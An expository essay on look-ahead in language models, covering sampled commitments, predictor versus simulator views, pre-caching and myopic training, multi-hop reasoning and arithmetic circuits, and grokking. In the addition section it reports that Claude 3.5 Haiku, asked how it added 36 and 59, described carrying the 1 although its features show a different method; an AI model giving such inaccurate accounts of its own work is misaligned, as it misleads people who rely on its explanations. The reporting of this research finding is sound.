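A model can also commit to an improbable goal. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue plausibly, the model now has to predict what else someone who does would believe. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this process to a game of 20 questions in which the player answering has never settled on an object. Each answer rules out some objects, until few fit all the answers so far.

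A model can treat its own earlier words as evidence without harm when it is free to decide the matter, as it is with the noun. Doing so leads to errors when the hidden variable is a fact about the world. Ortega and colleagues give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, picks each box half the time. It then gives the prize a probability of one, instead of the correct one half, because the chosen box always held the prize in the records.

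*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mistake in a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author had often seen the paper, so the name was good evidence of who wrote it. The model treats its own guess as equally good evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author. A larger model trained on more of the same data would not avoid this, because the prediction is correct for text that people wrote.

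### Why an inferred goal is not a preference

A model that has written "an" and continues with "accountant" doesn't necessarily prefer that ending. If it had sampled "a" instead, it would have continued with "bookkeeper" just as readily. A system that preferred to end on "accountant" would avoid writing "a", but pretraining never rewards this because it is consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't reward a token for the text it leads to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes this blindness in its definition of a predictive model. Such a model may still write text that works towards a goal if it is predicting a person who would.

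Predicting someone who succeeds is also different from trying to succeed. Douglas and colleagues show this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because they usually fail to follow it with two more. Two thirds of winning games therefore start with a heart.

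When asked to play as a winner would, the model opens with a heart two thirds of the time. If it opens with a diamond, it always plays two more diamonds, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same. Overall it wins two games in three, although it would win every game if it always opened with a diamond. The model predicts winners correctly, but it chooses its first card as if one of the random players would choose the other two.

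Further training can close this gap. If the model trains repeatedly on its own winning games, the odds of a diamond opening double each round, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining leads to optimal play in the limit. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a slower version that needs no reward. A model writes a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of pretraining reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation.

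### Text that leaves out the work behind it

Predicting a text can take more work than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the line "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the 89. If the line had been "89 × 97 = 8633", multiplying would have been enough. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) uses lists of products followed by their prime factors to argue that a predictor may need more ability than the person whose text it predicts. He adds that GPT models obviously won't be able to factor the products of large primes.

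The author of a planned text often has information or time that a model predicting the text lacks. A novelist can write the last chapter and then go back to plant a clue in the second, but the model has to predict the clue without having the last chapter as input. The results section of a scientific paper may report months of laboratory work in a few lines. Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on some texts, while a network has only a fixed number of layers to predict each word.

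Predicting even mistakes takes skill. An actress playing someone who makes errors has to know which errors that person would make, but she need not be prone to them herself. Karvonen's chess model is a modest real example, since it could play better than it usually did.

A network may be unable to do what the loss rewards. A model that can't factor a number, for example, spreads its probability over many candidates and has a higher loss. Andreas notes that a network of fixed depth can't in general reproduce standard planning algorithms, which search through branching possibilities with no fixed limit on the computation. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that nothing suggests real architectures could become good enough at prediction for the extreme examples to matter.

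Another reply disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, on the grounds that the human brain also predicts its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. On this view, the two tasks can be compared only at particular levels of performance. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the narrower idea that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. His examples do refute that idea as a claim about the objective, because better prediction still lowers the loss after the model has passed human ability, but they don't show how far a given network will get.

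### Predictors, simulators and models of agents

Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models are predictors, not imitators or simulators. A reviewer of his post objected that his argument is about the training task, while his conclusion is about the trained network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people who call an AI just a next-token predictor confuse levels of description, and that on the level where this is true of an AI, humans are predictors of their next sensation. The reviewer's objection seems right, because "predictor" describes what pretraining rewards, and networks with very different internal computations could earn the same reward.

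The simulator view describes what happens when a model generates text. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains it by analogy with physics: the network has learned the laws by which text develops, and characters appear in the text as objects do in a physical world. On this view, goals belong to the characters, so the same network can write both sides of a quarrel. This fits the way sampling commits a model to a goal. It also suggests a test in which someone stops a game of 20 questions and samples the final answer several times. A model that never chose an object should name different ones that all fit the earlier answers, whereas a person who had chosen an object would name the same one every time.

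*Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes a language model as a "simulator", but expressly does not claim that the network explicitly represents each character. We therefore can't infer from this view whether a network had represented "accountant" before it wrote "an".

Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text as a person's intentions would. Researchers can test this claim by looking inside the network. His evidence is weakest for desires. Lin and colleagues gave models of the time questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. The models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. These results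 are consistent with the models inferring a goal of telling the truth, but nobody located that goal inside the models, and the prompts differed in many other ways.

Andreas also shows where the inference fails. A version of GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Each sentence is fine alone, but an author with coherent beliefs would not write both.

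Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable model would simulate only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They think the model represents hidden states of the world and infers from the text which states probably produced it. For example, a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is already there. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, which affect the text less.

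Othello-GPT supports the broader view, since it tracked the board in random games, where the players had no goals to infer. Hubinger and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and list alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They are also unsure how well their account describes models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer.

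## How errors on later tokens train computation at earlier ones

A model that infers "accountant" before it writes the article also reduces its loss at the noun. In a transformer, the error at the noun can train this earlier inference because gradients pass backwards through attention to the computation at earlier positions.

### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

The smallest example has one weight, $w$, and two positions. Position 1 receives a number $x$ and stores $h=wx$, which has no effect on its own prediction. Position 2 reads $h$ and uses it as its prediction of another number, $y$. If the loss at position 2 is half the squared error, then

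$$L=\tfrac12(wx-y)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=(wx-y)\,x.$$

Suppose $w=1$, $x=2$ and $y=6$. Position 2 predicts 2, which gives a loss of 8, and the gradient is $(2-6)\times 2=-8$. The gradient is negative, so a larger $w$ would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves $w$ from 1 to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining error, so $w$ approaches 3 and the prediction approaches 6. Position 1 learns to triple its input solely because this reduces the error at position 2, even though tripling is useless for its own prediction.

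The same thing happens in a language model, where every position has a loss of its own. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights that runs at position $i$. All the copies are identical, but we can still ask how the loss would change if only one of them changed. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j=\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big).$$

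The first term in the brackets comes from the loss at position $i$, and the second comes from the losses at all later positions. Losses at earlier positions don't appear because the causal mask prevents position $i$ from affecting them.

For a text with 64 predictions, the gradient has 64 terms that link a position to its own loss and 2,016 that link a position to a later one's loss, but the larger group doesn't necessarily have more effect. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The part from each position's own loss was larger throughout training.

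How strongly a later loss affects an earlier position depends on attention. If position 2 gives position 1 an attention weight of only 0.01 and reads nothing useful elsewhere, its prediction is 0.02 and the gradient on $w$ is about −0.12 instead of −8. The softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, so a little of the gradient signal always reaches the earlier position. But a useful computation at one position and an attention head that reads its result have to develop together, because each is of little use without the other.

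What the last layer adds to a position's residual stream gets no gradient from the losses at later positions, because those positions can't attend to it.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The example shows pre-caching, because position 1 computes something that only position 2 can use. Wu and colleagues contrast this with a second explanation, breadcrumbs, in which the features that most help the present prediction may be the same ones that help later. The example becomes a case of breadcrumbs if position 1 also has to predict 6 from $h$. Position 1's loss then has a gradient of −8, which would move $w$ to 1.8 on its own. Position 2 benefits from this change even if its own error contributes nothing to it.

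Under both explanations, the finished model has a useful number at position 1, so probing it can't distinguish them. Wu and colleagues separate them by removing the later terms from the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still uses earlier states to make predictions, but the backward pass treats those states as constants (a stop-gradient). With this change, $w$ has a gradient of 0 and stays at 1 in the original example, but still approaches 3 in the breadcrumbs version.

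The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best model overall. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for the task, but this does not show that a particular model avoids pre-caching, because the helpful and harmful effects of looking only at the present can cancel out.

For example, suppose that position 1 has to predict 2 from $h$ while position 2 still has to predict 6. Myopic training leaves $h$ at 2, for losses of 0 and 8. Normal training settles on $h=4$, where each position has a loss of 2. Myopic training therefore has a loss 2 lower at position 1 and 6 higher at position 2, which makes the gap 4. Wu and colleagues call these two differences the myopia bonus and the myopia malus. They also estimate a local bonus, which is how much each position could improve if the earlier states stayed as they were, to measure how much worse a given model predicts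 the next token because it also computes for later ones.

They prove that deleting the later terms leads to a solution that is optimal in this short-sighted sense, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the gap for a real transformer is an estimate from particular training runs.

### Tasks that require preparation

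Wu and colleagues first built a task on which pre-caching should matter a great deal. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct answer is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the number it has just received. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines for the previous ten numbers. The model never needs the sine for a number at that number's own position.

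A two-layer transformer can solve this if the first layer computes the sine of the number at each position and the second layer fetches ten of these sines and adds them. Otherwise, the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines itself, which is much harder with the same number of weights.

With $p=0.3$, the normally trained model had a normalised loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03. Always answering zero would give 1.26. With $p=1$, the myopic model scored exactly 1.26, so it had learned nothing useful. The probe results were consistent with the two-step method. After the first layer, the state at each position held the sine of its own number but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it also held information about the earlier sines.

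The normally trained model computed the sines in advance even when later positions rarely used them. With $p=0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The model's loss was still only 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. A very small expected benefit was enough to train the computation, presumably because no other computation at that position required the capacity.

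In a less artificial test, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Normal and myopic training both gave nearly perfect results when at least one of the numbers had three digits or fewer. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the normally trained network got 99% of the products right and the myopic one got 26%.

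They then looked for computation at positions where the text is trivial to predict. They used numbers of at most five digits, wrote them backwards and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Padded to ten digits, 73 becomes 3700000000. The last five digits are then always zero, so predicting them is trivial, and a network could use those positions to work on the product.

The normally trained network did better with the longer padding and got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that later losses can teach a network to compute on such filler tokens. Myopic training doesn't teach this, and they think the longer input also makes it harder for the myopic network to attend to the right digits.

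### Myopic training on ordinary text

To measure how much pre-caching ordinary text requires, Wu and colleagues trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million short excerpts from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The normally trained network reached a loss of 3.28, and the myopic one reached 3.40. A third network, which could not read earlier positions, did much worse, with a loss of 5.33.

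Access to earlier positions thus lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. Nearly all the information it used from earlier positions was what those positions had computed for their own predictions. The missing 0.12 means it gave the actual next token a probability about 11% lower on average.

Wu and colleagues trained another network to concentrate entirely on the next token by taking its earlier states from a frozen copy of the normal network. Its loss was 3.26, an improvement of 0.02, so this local bonus was smaller still. If normal training gave up much accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones, this network should have improved more.

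The myopic network did better than the other network on the first few tokens of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on. It soon fell behind, as its lack of information prepared at earlier tokens began to matter.

Wu and colleagues continued training open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, half of them normally and half myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between normal and myopic training grew with each increase in model size. They interpret this as a sign that larger models depend more on pre-caching.

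This evidence is weaker than a comparison of models trained from scratch would be. All these models started from checkpoints that had already undergone normal training, so even the myopic ones began with whatever pre-caching those checkpoints had learned. The larger models also trained in smaller batches, so the largest received about 156,000 updates from the same 10 million excerpts, while the smallest received about 20,000. The growth could partly reflect these extra updates, which gave the largest model more opportunity to lose the pre-caching it started with.

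In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) use a different design to test whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same vectors. They divide the gradient as Wu and colleagues do, into a part for the present prediction and a part for the states that later positions read. They insert an extra position after every token to make the prediction. Later positions lose access to this extra position after 64 tokens, but the state at the original token remains available to all of them.

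In tests at five model sizes, this design reduced the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model (53 million parameters) and by 0.068 in the largest (1.68 billion). Much of the gain came from the extra computation. At the largest size, a control model that used the extra step for both jobs reduced the loss by 0.048, which leaves 0.020 for separating them. The gain from separation was nearly the same at every size.

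That is close to the local bonus of 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found, although the two experiments measure different things. Most of Monea and colleagues' comparisons used one run per design, but a repetition with three runs at 131 million parameters gave a statistically significant advantage over every alternative. The competition seems to be real but fairly mild. Their figure may understate it, because the nearest 64 tokens still use information from the predicting positions, which therefore do some preparation too.

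### Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation can also develop at positions where its result is never used. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs leave out this case, since both assume that the result is used somewhere. Suppose the example has a third position, which also receives a 2 and has to predict 6 from its own $wx$. The loss at that position moves $w$ to 1.8, so position 1 now stores 3.6 too, even if no other position ever uses it.

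Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing and treat it as one of three sources of a feature. They choose one layer and one position $i$, and calculate each loss $L_j$ twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient on the residual stream at that place. The stop-gradient removes exactly the part of the gradient that passes through the chosen state. Subtracting the second gradient from the first therefore recovers that part:

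$$g_{\text{direct}}=\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{sg}},$$

$$g_{\text{pre-cached}}=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right),$$

$$g_{\text{shared}}=\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}.$$

The full gradient is the sum of three parts. The direct part comes from the prediction at the chosen position, the pre-caching part comes from later predictions that depend on the state there, and the shared part is everything that bypasses that state. The terms with a stop-gradient cancel when the three are added.

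The labels depend on the position we choose. If an error at position 9 trains a computation at position 5, it counts as pre-caching for position 5 but as sharing for position 3. A large shared part therefore doesn't mean pre-caching is unimportant to the network as a whole.

Rofin and colleagues can remove two of the sources during training. They remove pre-caching with myopic training. To remove sharing, they use one set of weights before a certain position and another after it, while the second set can still use the states the first produces.

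They tried every combination on two tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Each sequence in the first task, Majority, starts with ten random tokens and continues with whichever token was most frequent among them. A single attention head can count the tokens when the answer is due, so the task needs no preparation. All the models learned it, with accuracies between 96% and 100%.

The normally trained models nevertheless tracked the most frequent token during the random part of the sequence, where this couldn't help predict the next one. The main cause was circuit sharing, in which weights trained to count tokens for the second half of the sequence also ran the same count in the first half.

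In Conditioned Majority, the sequence continues with the token that most often came directly after an A. The natural solution uses two layers. In the first, each position records whether the token before it was an A. In the second, the position that predicts the answer uses those records to count the tokens that followed an A. The record doesn't help predict the next token during the random part, so only losses on later tokens can train the model to compute it.

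Normally trained models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, while myopic models got it right only 76% of the time. Using separate weights for the two halves changed neither result, so circuit sharing could not make up for the missing pre-caching. According to Rofin and colleagues, the same problem affects many computations that combine two layers of attention. If the first step doesn't help predict the next token at any position, myopic training provides no signal for learning it.

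Pre-caching clearly produced the record only when the two halves had separate weights. When they shared weights, no single source dominated, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that those models had found a less reliable shortcut.

### Where features came from in Othello and in children's stories

For larger tasks, Rofin and colleagues trace the sources of a feature without switching any of them off. They train a network and fit a linear probe for the feature, then retrain the network from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. At every step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form. They add up these movements over the run to get each part's influence.

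In Othello, they used this method to find out why a network represents a disc less accurately when its colour doesn't affect the current legal moves. The 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each source were:

| Source | Discs that affect the legal moves | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
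| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning explains most of the difference between the columns. Its influence is indistinguishable from zero for a disc that doesn't matter to the current move. Pre-caching and sharing still train the network to track that disc, and sharing probably contributes more. With sharing, the weights trained to track a disc at moves where it matters are also used at moves where it doesn't.

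The table shows the effect of pre-caching at only one position at a time, where it looks minor. When Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to remove it at every position, the network learned less stably, predicted less well and represented the board much less accurately. The intervals come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, and the results for individual squares varied considerably during a game.

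They also trained small networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs, the normally trained networks reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. The difference of 0.76 means the myopic networks gave the actual next token, on average, less than half the probability the normal ones did.

Probes read parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words about as well from the myopic networks' states as from those of normal networks. Consistent with this, direct learning contributed much more than pre-caching to both kinds of grammatical information in influence measurements on a normal network. This makes sense for English, where knowing that the current word is an adjective immediately helps to predict the next one.

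One feature, each token's position in the original story, behaved differently. Rofin and colleagues probed for it in networks that saw only 64-token excerpts. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did. The influence of pre-caching also appeared fairly abruptly during training, which they take as a hint that a circuit involving the feature was forming.

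They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching while simple syntax does not. The claim about syntax is well supported. For the claim about coherence, they measured loss rather than the coherence of the stories the networks wrote, so we mostly don't know what the myopic networks were missing.

### Why the two myopia gaps differ

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, since everything such a model computes serves the next token. Some developers might consider using one if its loss were 0.12 higher, but a gap of 0.76 is more than six times as large and would make the model much worse.

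Both studies used 64-token excerpts, but little else was the same:

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | TinyStories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per position | 768 | 128 |
| Updates in training | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Later losses train the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values | yes | no |

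The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, so size alone would predict a smaller gap in this much smaller network, but its gap is larger. Depth could explain this, because a four-layer network has less room to make up for work that wasn't done at an earlier position. The small networks also trained for far fewer updates, and myopic ones may learn more slowly. Preparation might help with children's stories because they keep returning to the same few characters, but the stories might also be simple enough to make it unnecessary.

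The difference in the last row of the table looks the most important. Attention multiplies an earlier state by the key and value matrices before using it. Wu and colleagues apply the stop-gradient before this multiplication, so a later loss can't change the earlier state but can still train the matrices. Rofin and colleagues, who describe their method as the same, apply it after the multiplication. A later loss then can't train the matrices on earlier positions either, so the matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself.

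The two-position example shows how much this can matter. Suppose position 2 multiplies $h$ by a value weight $v$ before using it, so its prediction is $vwx$, and $v$ and $w$ both start at 1. In Wu and colleagues' version, $h$ stays at 2, but $v$ has a gradient of −8 and approaches 3. The prediction becomes 6, as it would with normal training, so the gap is zero. In Rofin and colleagues' version, neither weight changes, so the prediction stays at 2 and the gap is 8.

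A real network would lose less than this. Its queries and the matrix that maps attention's output into the residual stream still train in both versions, and they can partly adapt to keys and values that were not optimised for them. But the stricter version blocks both learning to prepare information for later positions and learning to fetch it. Only the first is what Wu and colleagues meant by pre-caching.

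In the more lenient version, the key and value matrices can supply a missing multiplication but not a missing sine, because they are linear. The myopic network therefore still failed at the sum of sines.

This explanation is inferred from how the two studies describe their methods. Neither study trained the same network on the same text with the stop-gradient in both places, an experiment that would take little compute at the size of the TinyStories networks. Until someone does it, 0.12 is the better estimate of what pre-caching contributes to a small model of ordinary text, and 0.76 should not count as evidence that modeling stories takes six times as much pre-caching.

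### Pre-cached features in a larger model

Retraining a large language model to trace its features would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They took the model's features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or the start of a function in code.

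For each feature, they found texts in which it was especially active, removed it at the most active token and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. If $d_1$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_2$, $d_3$ and so on are the changes in the predictions after that, the score is

$$Q=\frac{d_2+d_3+\cdots}{d_1}.$$

A high score means that the feature matters mainly for later tokens. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the end of training. $Q$ doesn't show why a feature first developed.

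The 14,565 features with a measurable effect had very different scores. One for class and method definitions in program code scored about 13,700. One for the article "An" scored only 0.011, as expected, since "An" mainly restricts the next word. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. A feature for web pages that load scripts and stylesheets had the lowest score, 0.002.

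Rofin and colleagues suggest that programming languages call for pre-caching because a reader has to keep track of nested structures. In support of this, the model wrote more code and punctuation when they amplified features with high scores, but not when they amplified features with low scores. The link to formal text still depends on labels from two other language models, one that described the features and one that sorted the descriptions.

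They then tested whether the pre-cached features are the ones that make future tokens readable from a model's state. They trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features contributed to its predictions. A feature's contribution correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to the map than the features that mattered for the next token.

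Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain look-ahead. It does suggest that most of the future information a linear probe can find is a by-product of present predictions, as with "time" after "Once upon". It also shows that pre-caching and look-ahead do not always occur together. A feature that marks the inside of a class definition can improve dozens of later predictions without indicating which token will appear five positions later.

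The result is much weaker evidence about latent planning. A planned word doesn't have to appear at a fixed distance, and a feature that represents one upcoming rhyme would barely affect a correlation over thousands of features, most of them unrelated to rhyme.

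## How layers work out intermediate results before a token is produced

Pre-caching carries results from one position to later ones. While producing a single token, a model can also work out one result in its earlier layers, use it in later layers to find a second, and write only the second. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

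### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A transformer could name the capital of the state containing Dallas in four steps. At the position of "Dallas", attention fetches information from the earlier words, which mention a state. Feedforward networks in the early layers then add a vector for Texas to the residual stream. In the middle layers, attention at the last word, "is", copies that vector, along with the information that the answer should be a capital. Later layers use both to add a vector that raises the logit of "Austin".

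Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the feedforward neurons. They then traced which features activated which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, activated features that promote the word "Austin".

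The replacement model only approximates the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the result by changing the same features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened the features that promote the names of capitals.

The best evidence that the model works out the state before naming its capital comes from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They took a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the model's Texas features, and activated the California features that normally appear when the prompt mentions Oakland instead. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features would not have had this effect.

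However, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which of the two produced it. They chose this example because the method worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is typical.

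In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied many more questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer that connects the two facts, called the bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers tested six open models and left out questions that a model could still answer without "Imagine" or "the performer of", since the model might be guessing a famous name or using a shortcut.

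To find out where each name first appears, Biran and colleagues copied internal states into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe whatever a state represents. At the last word of "the performer of Imagine", the bridge entity appeared in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared there at layer 8 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last word of the prompt, at layer 17. In most cases, they also detected relevant information passing from the first position to the second, mainly in the middle layers.

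This order does not hold for every question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applies the same decoding method to questions that need up to four facts. When Llama 3 correctly answered questions that needed three facts, the final answer was first readable at the last word at layer 5 on average, while the two intermediate answers became readable there at layers 15 and 18. A direct association between the question's wording and the answer could produce this pattern. Like probe results, the order in which names become readable is weaker evidence than an intervention like the one with California.

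### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" by working along two paths at the same time. Children learn to do this addition in sequence, from right to left: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results raise the probability of 95.

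Each path needs to solve only part of the problem. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to select the right one. An estimate of 92, for example, selects 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The model also doesn't need to carry a digit, which would make one part of the calculation depend on the result of another, so it can work on both parts at once and use fewer layers.

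When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added two numbers to get 95, its answer described carrying the 1. They found the same features active in this longer prompt as in the short one, so the description did not match the calculation. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

In a longer calculation, the result of an addition may be only an intermediate value. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the features for 4 + 5 promote "9", which would be the answer to "4 + 5 =". Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that the sum still has to be multiplied. When these are active, the features for 4 + 5 also activate a later part of the network that uses 9 to reach 27. Lindsey and colleagues call this evidence suggestive of a general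 strategy, in which the same features do the basic arithmetic and others determine how the network uses the result.

### Why training favours computing over memorising

A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, which a large model could easily memorise. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would have $10^{10}\times10^{10}=10^{20}$ entries. Even if a model with a trillion weights could store one entry per weight, it could hold only one in every hundred million entries.

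Memorising also fails because the training text contains only a tiny fraction of these sums. A weight change that stores one particular sum reduces the loss again only when that sum recurs. A change that improves the rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 helps with every such sum, which is one in fifty if all last digits are equally common. The gradients from all these sums push the same weights in the same direction.

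The model also applies this rule where no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

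A model that computes intermediate results still needs memory. No calculation can establish that Austin is the capital of Texas, so the model has to store that fact. Storing a direct association from Dallas to Austin also reduces the loss if the two names often appear together. Even the addition circuit contains a small memorised table of single-digit sums. Storing facts that are useful in many texts and combining them improves the model's predictions, provided that training finds a way to combine them.

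### Addition on a circle

Researchers can watch small networks switch from memorising answers to computing them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

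The network soon answered all the training problems correctly, but it did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement on new problems is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by treating them as rotations. A full circle returns to the starting point, so the combined rotation gives the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock illustrates this with 12 in place of 113. The number 8 corresponds to a turn of 240 degrees and 7 to a turn of 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full circle plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3.

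The network represents a turn by its sine and cosine. If $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, its embedding matrix turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and feedforward components combine them using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

These two numbers are intermediate variables. They represent the sum as an angle, before any answer has a logit. The output matrices then compute, for every possible answer $c$,

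$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.

With $k=1$ alone, the right answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998, so the network could hardly separate them. Instead, it adds up the cosines for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each value sends the numbers around the circle a different number of times. If all five cosines counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour −1.97.

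Deleting any of these five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except the parts the algorithm uses reduced the loss by 70%, so the deleted parts were slightly harmful. These experiments give unusually strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because they test both whether the network needs it and whether it is enough by itself.

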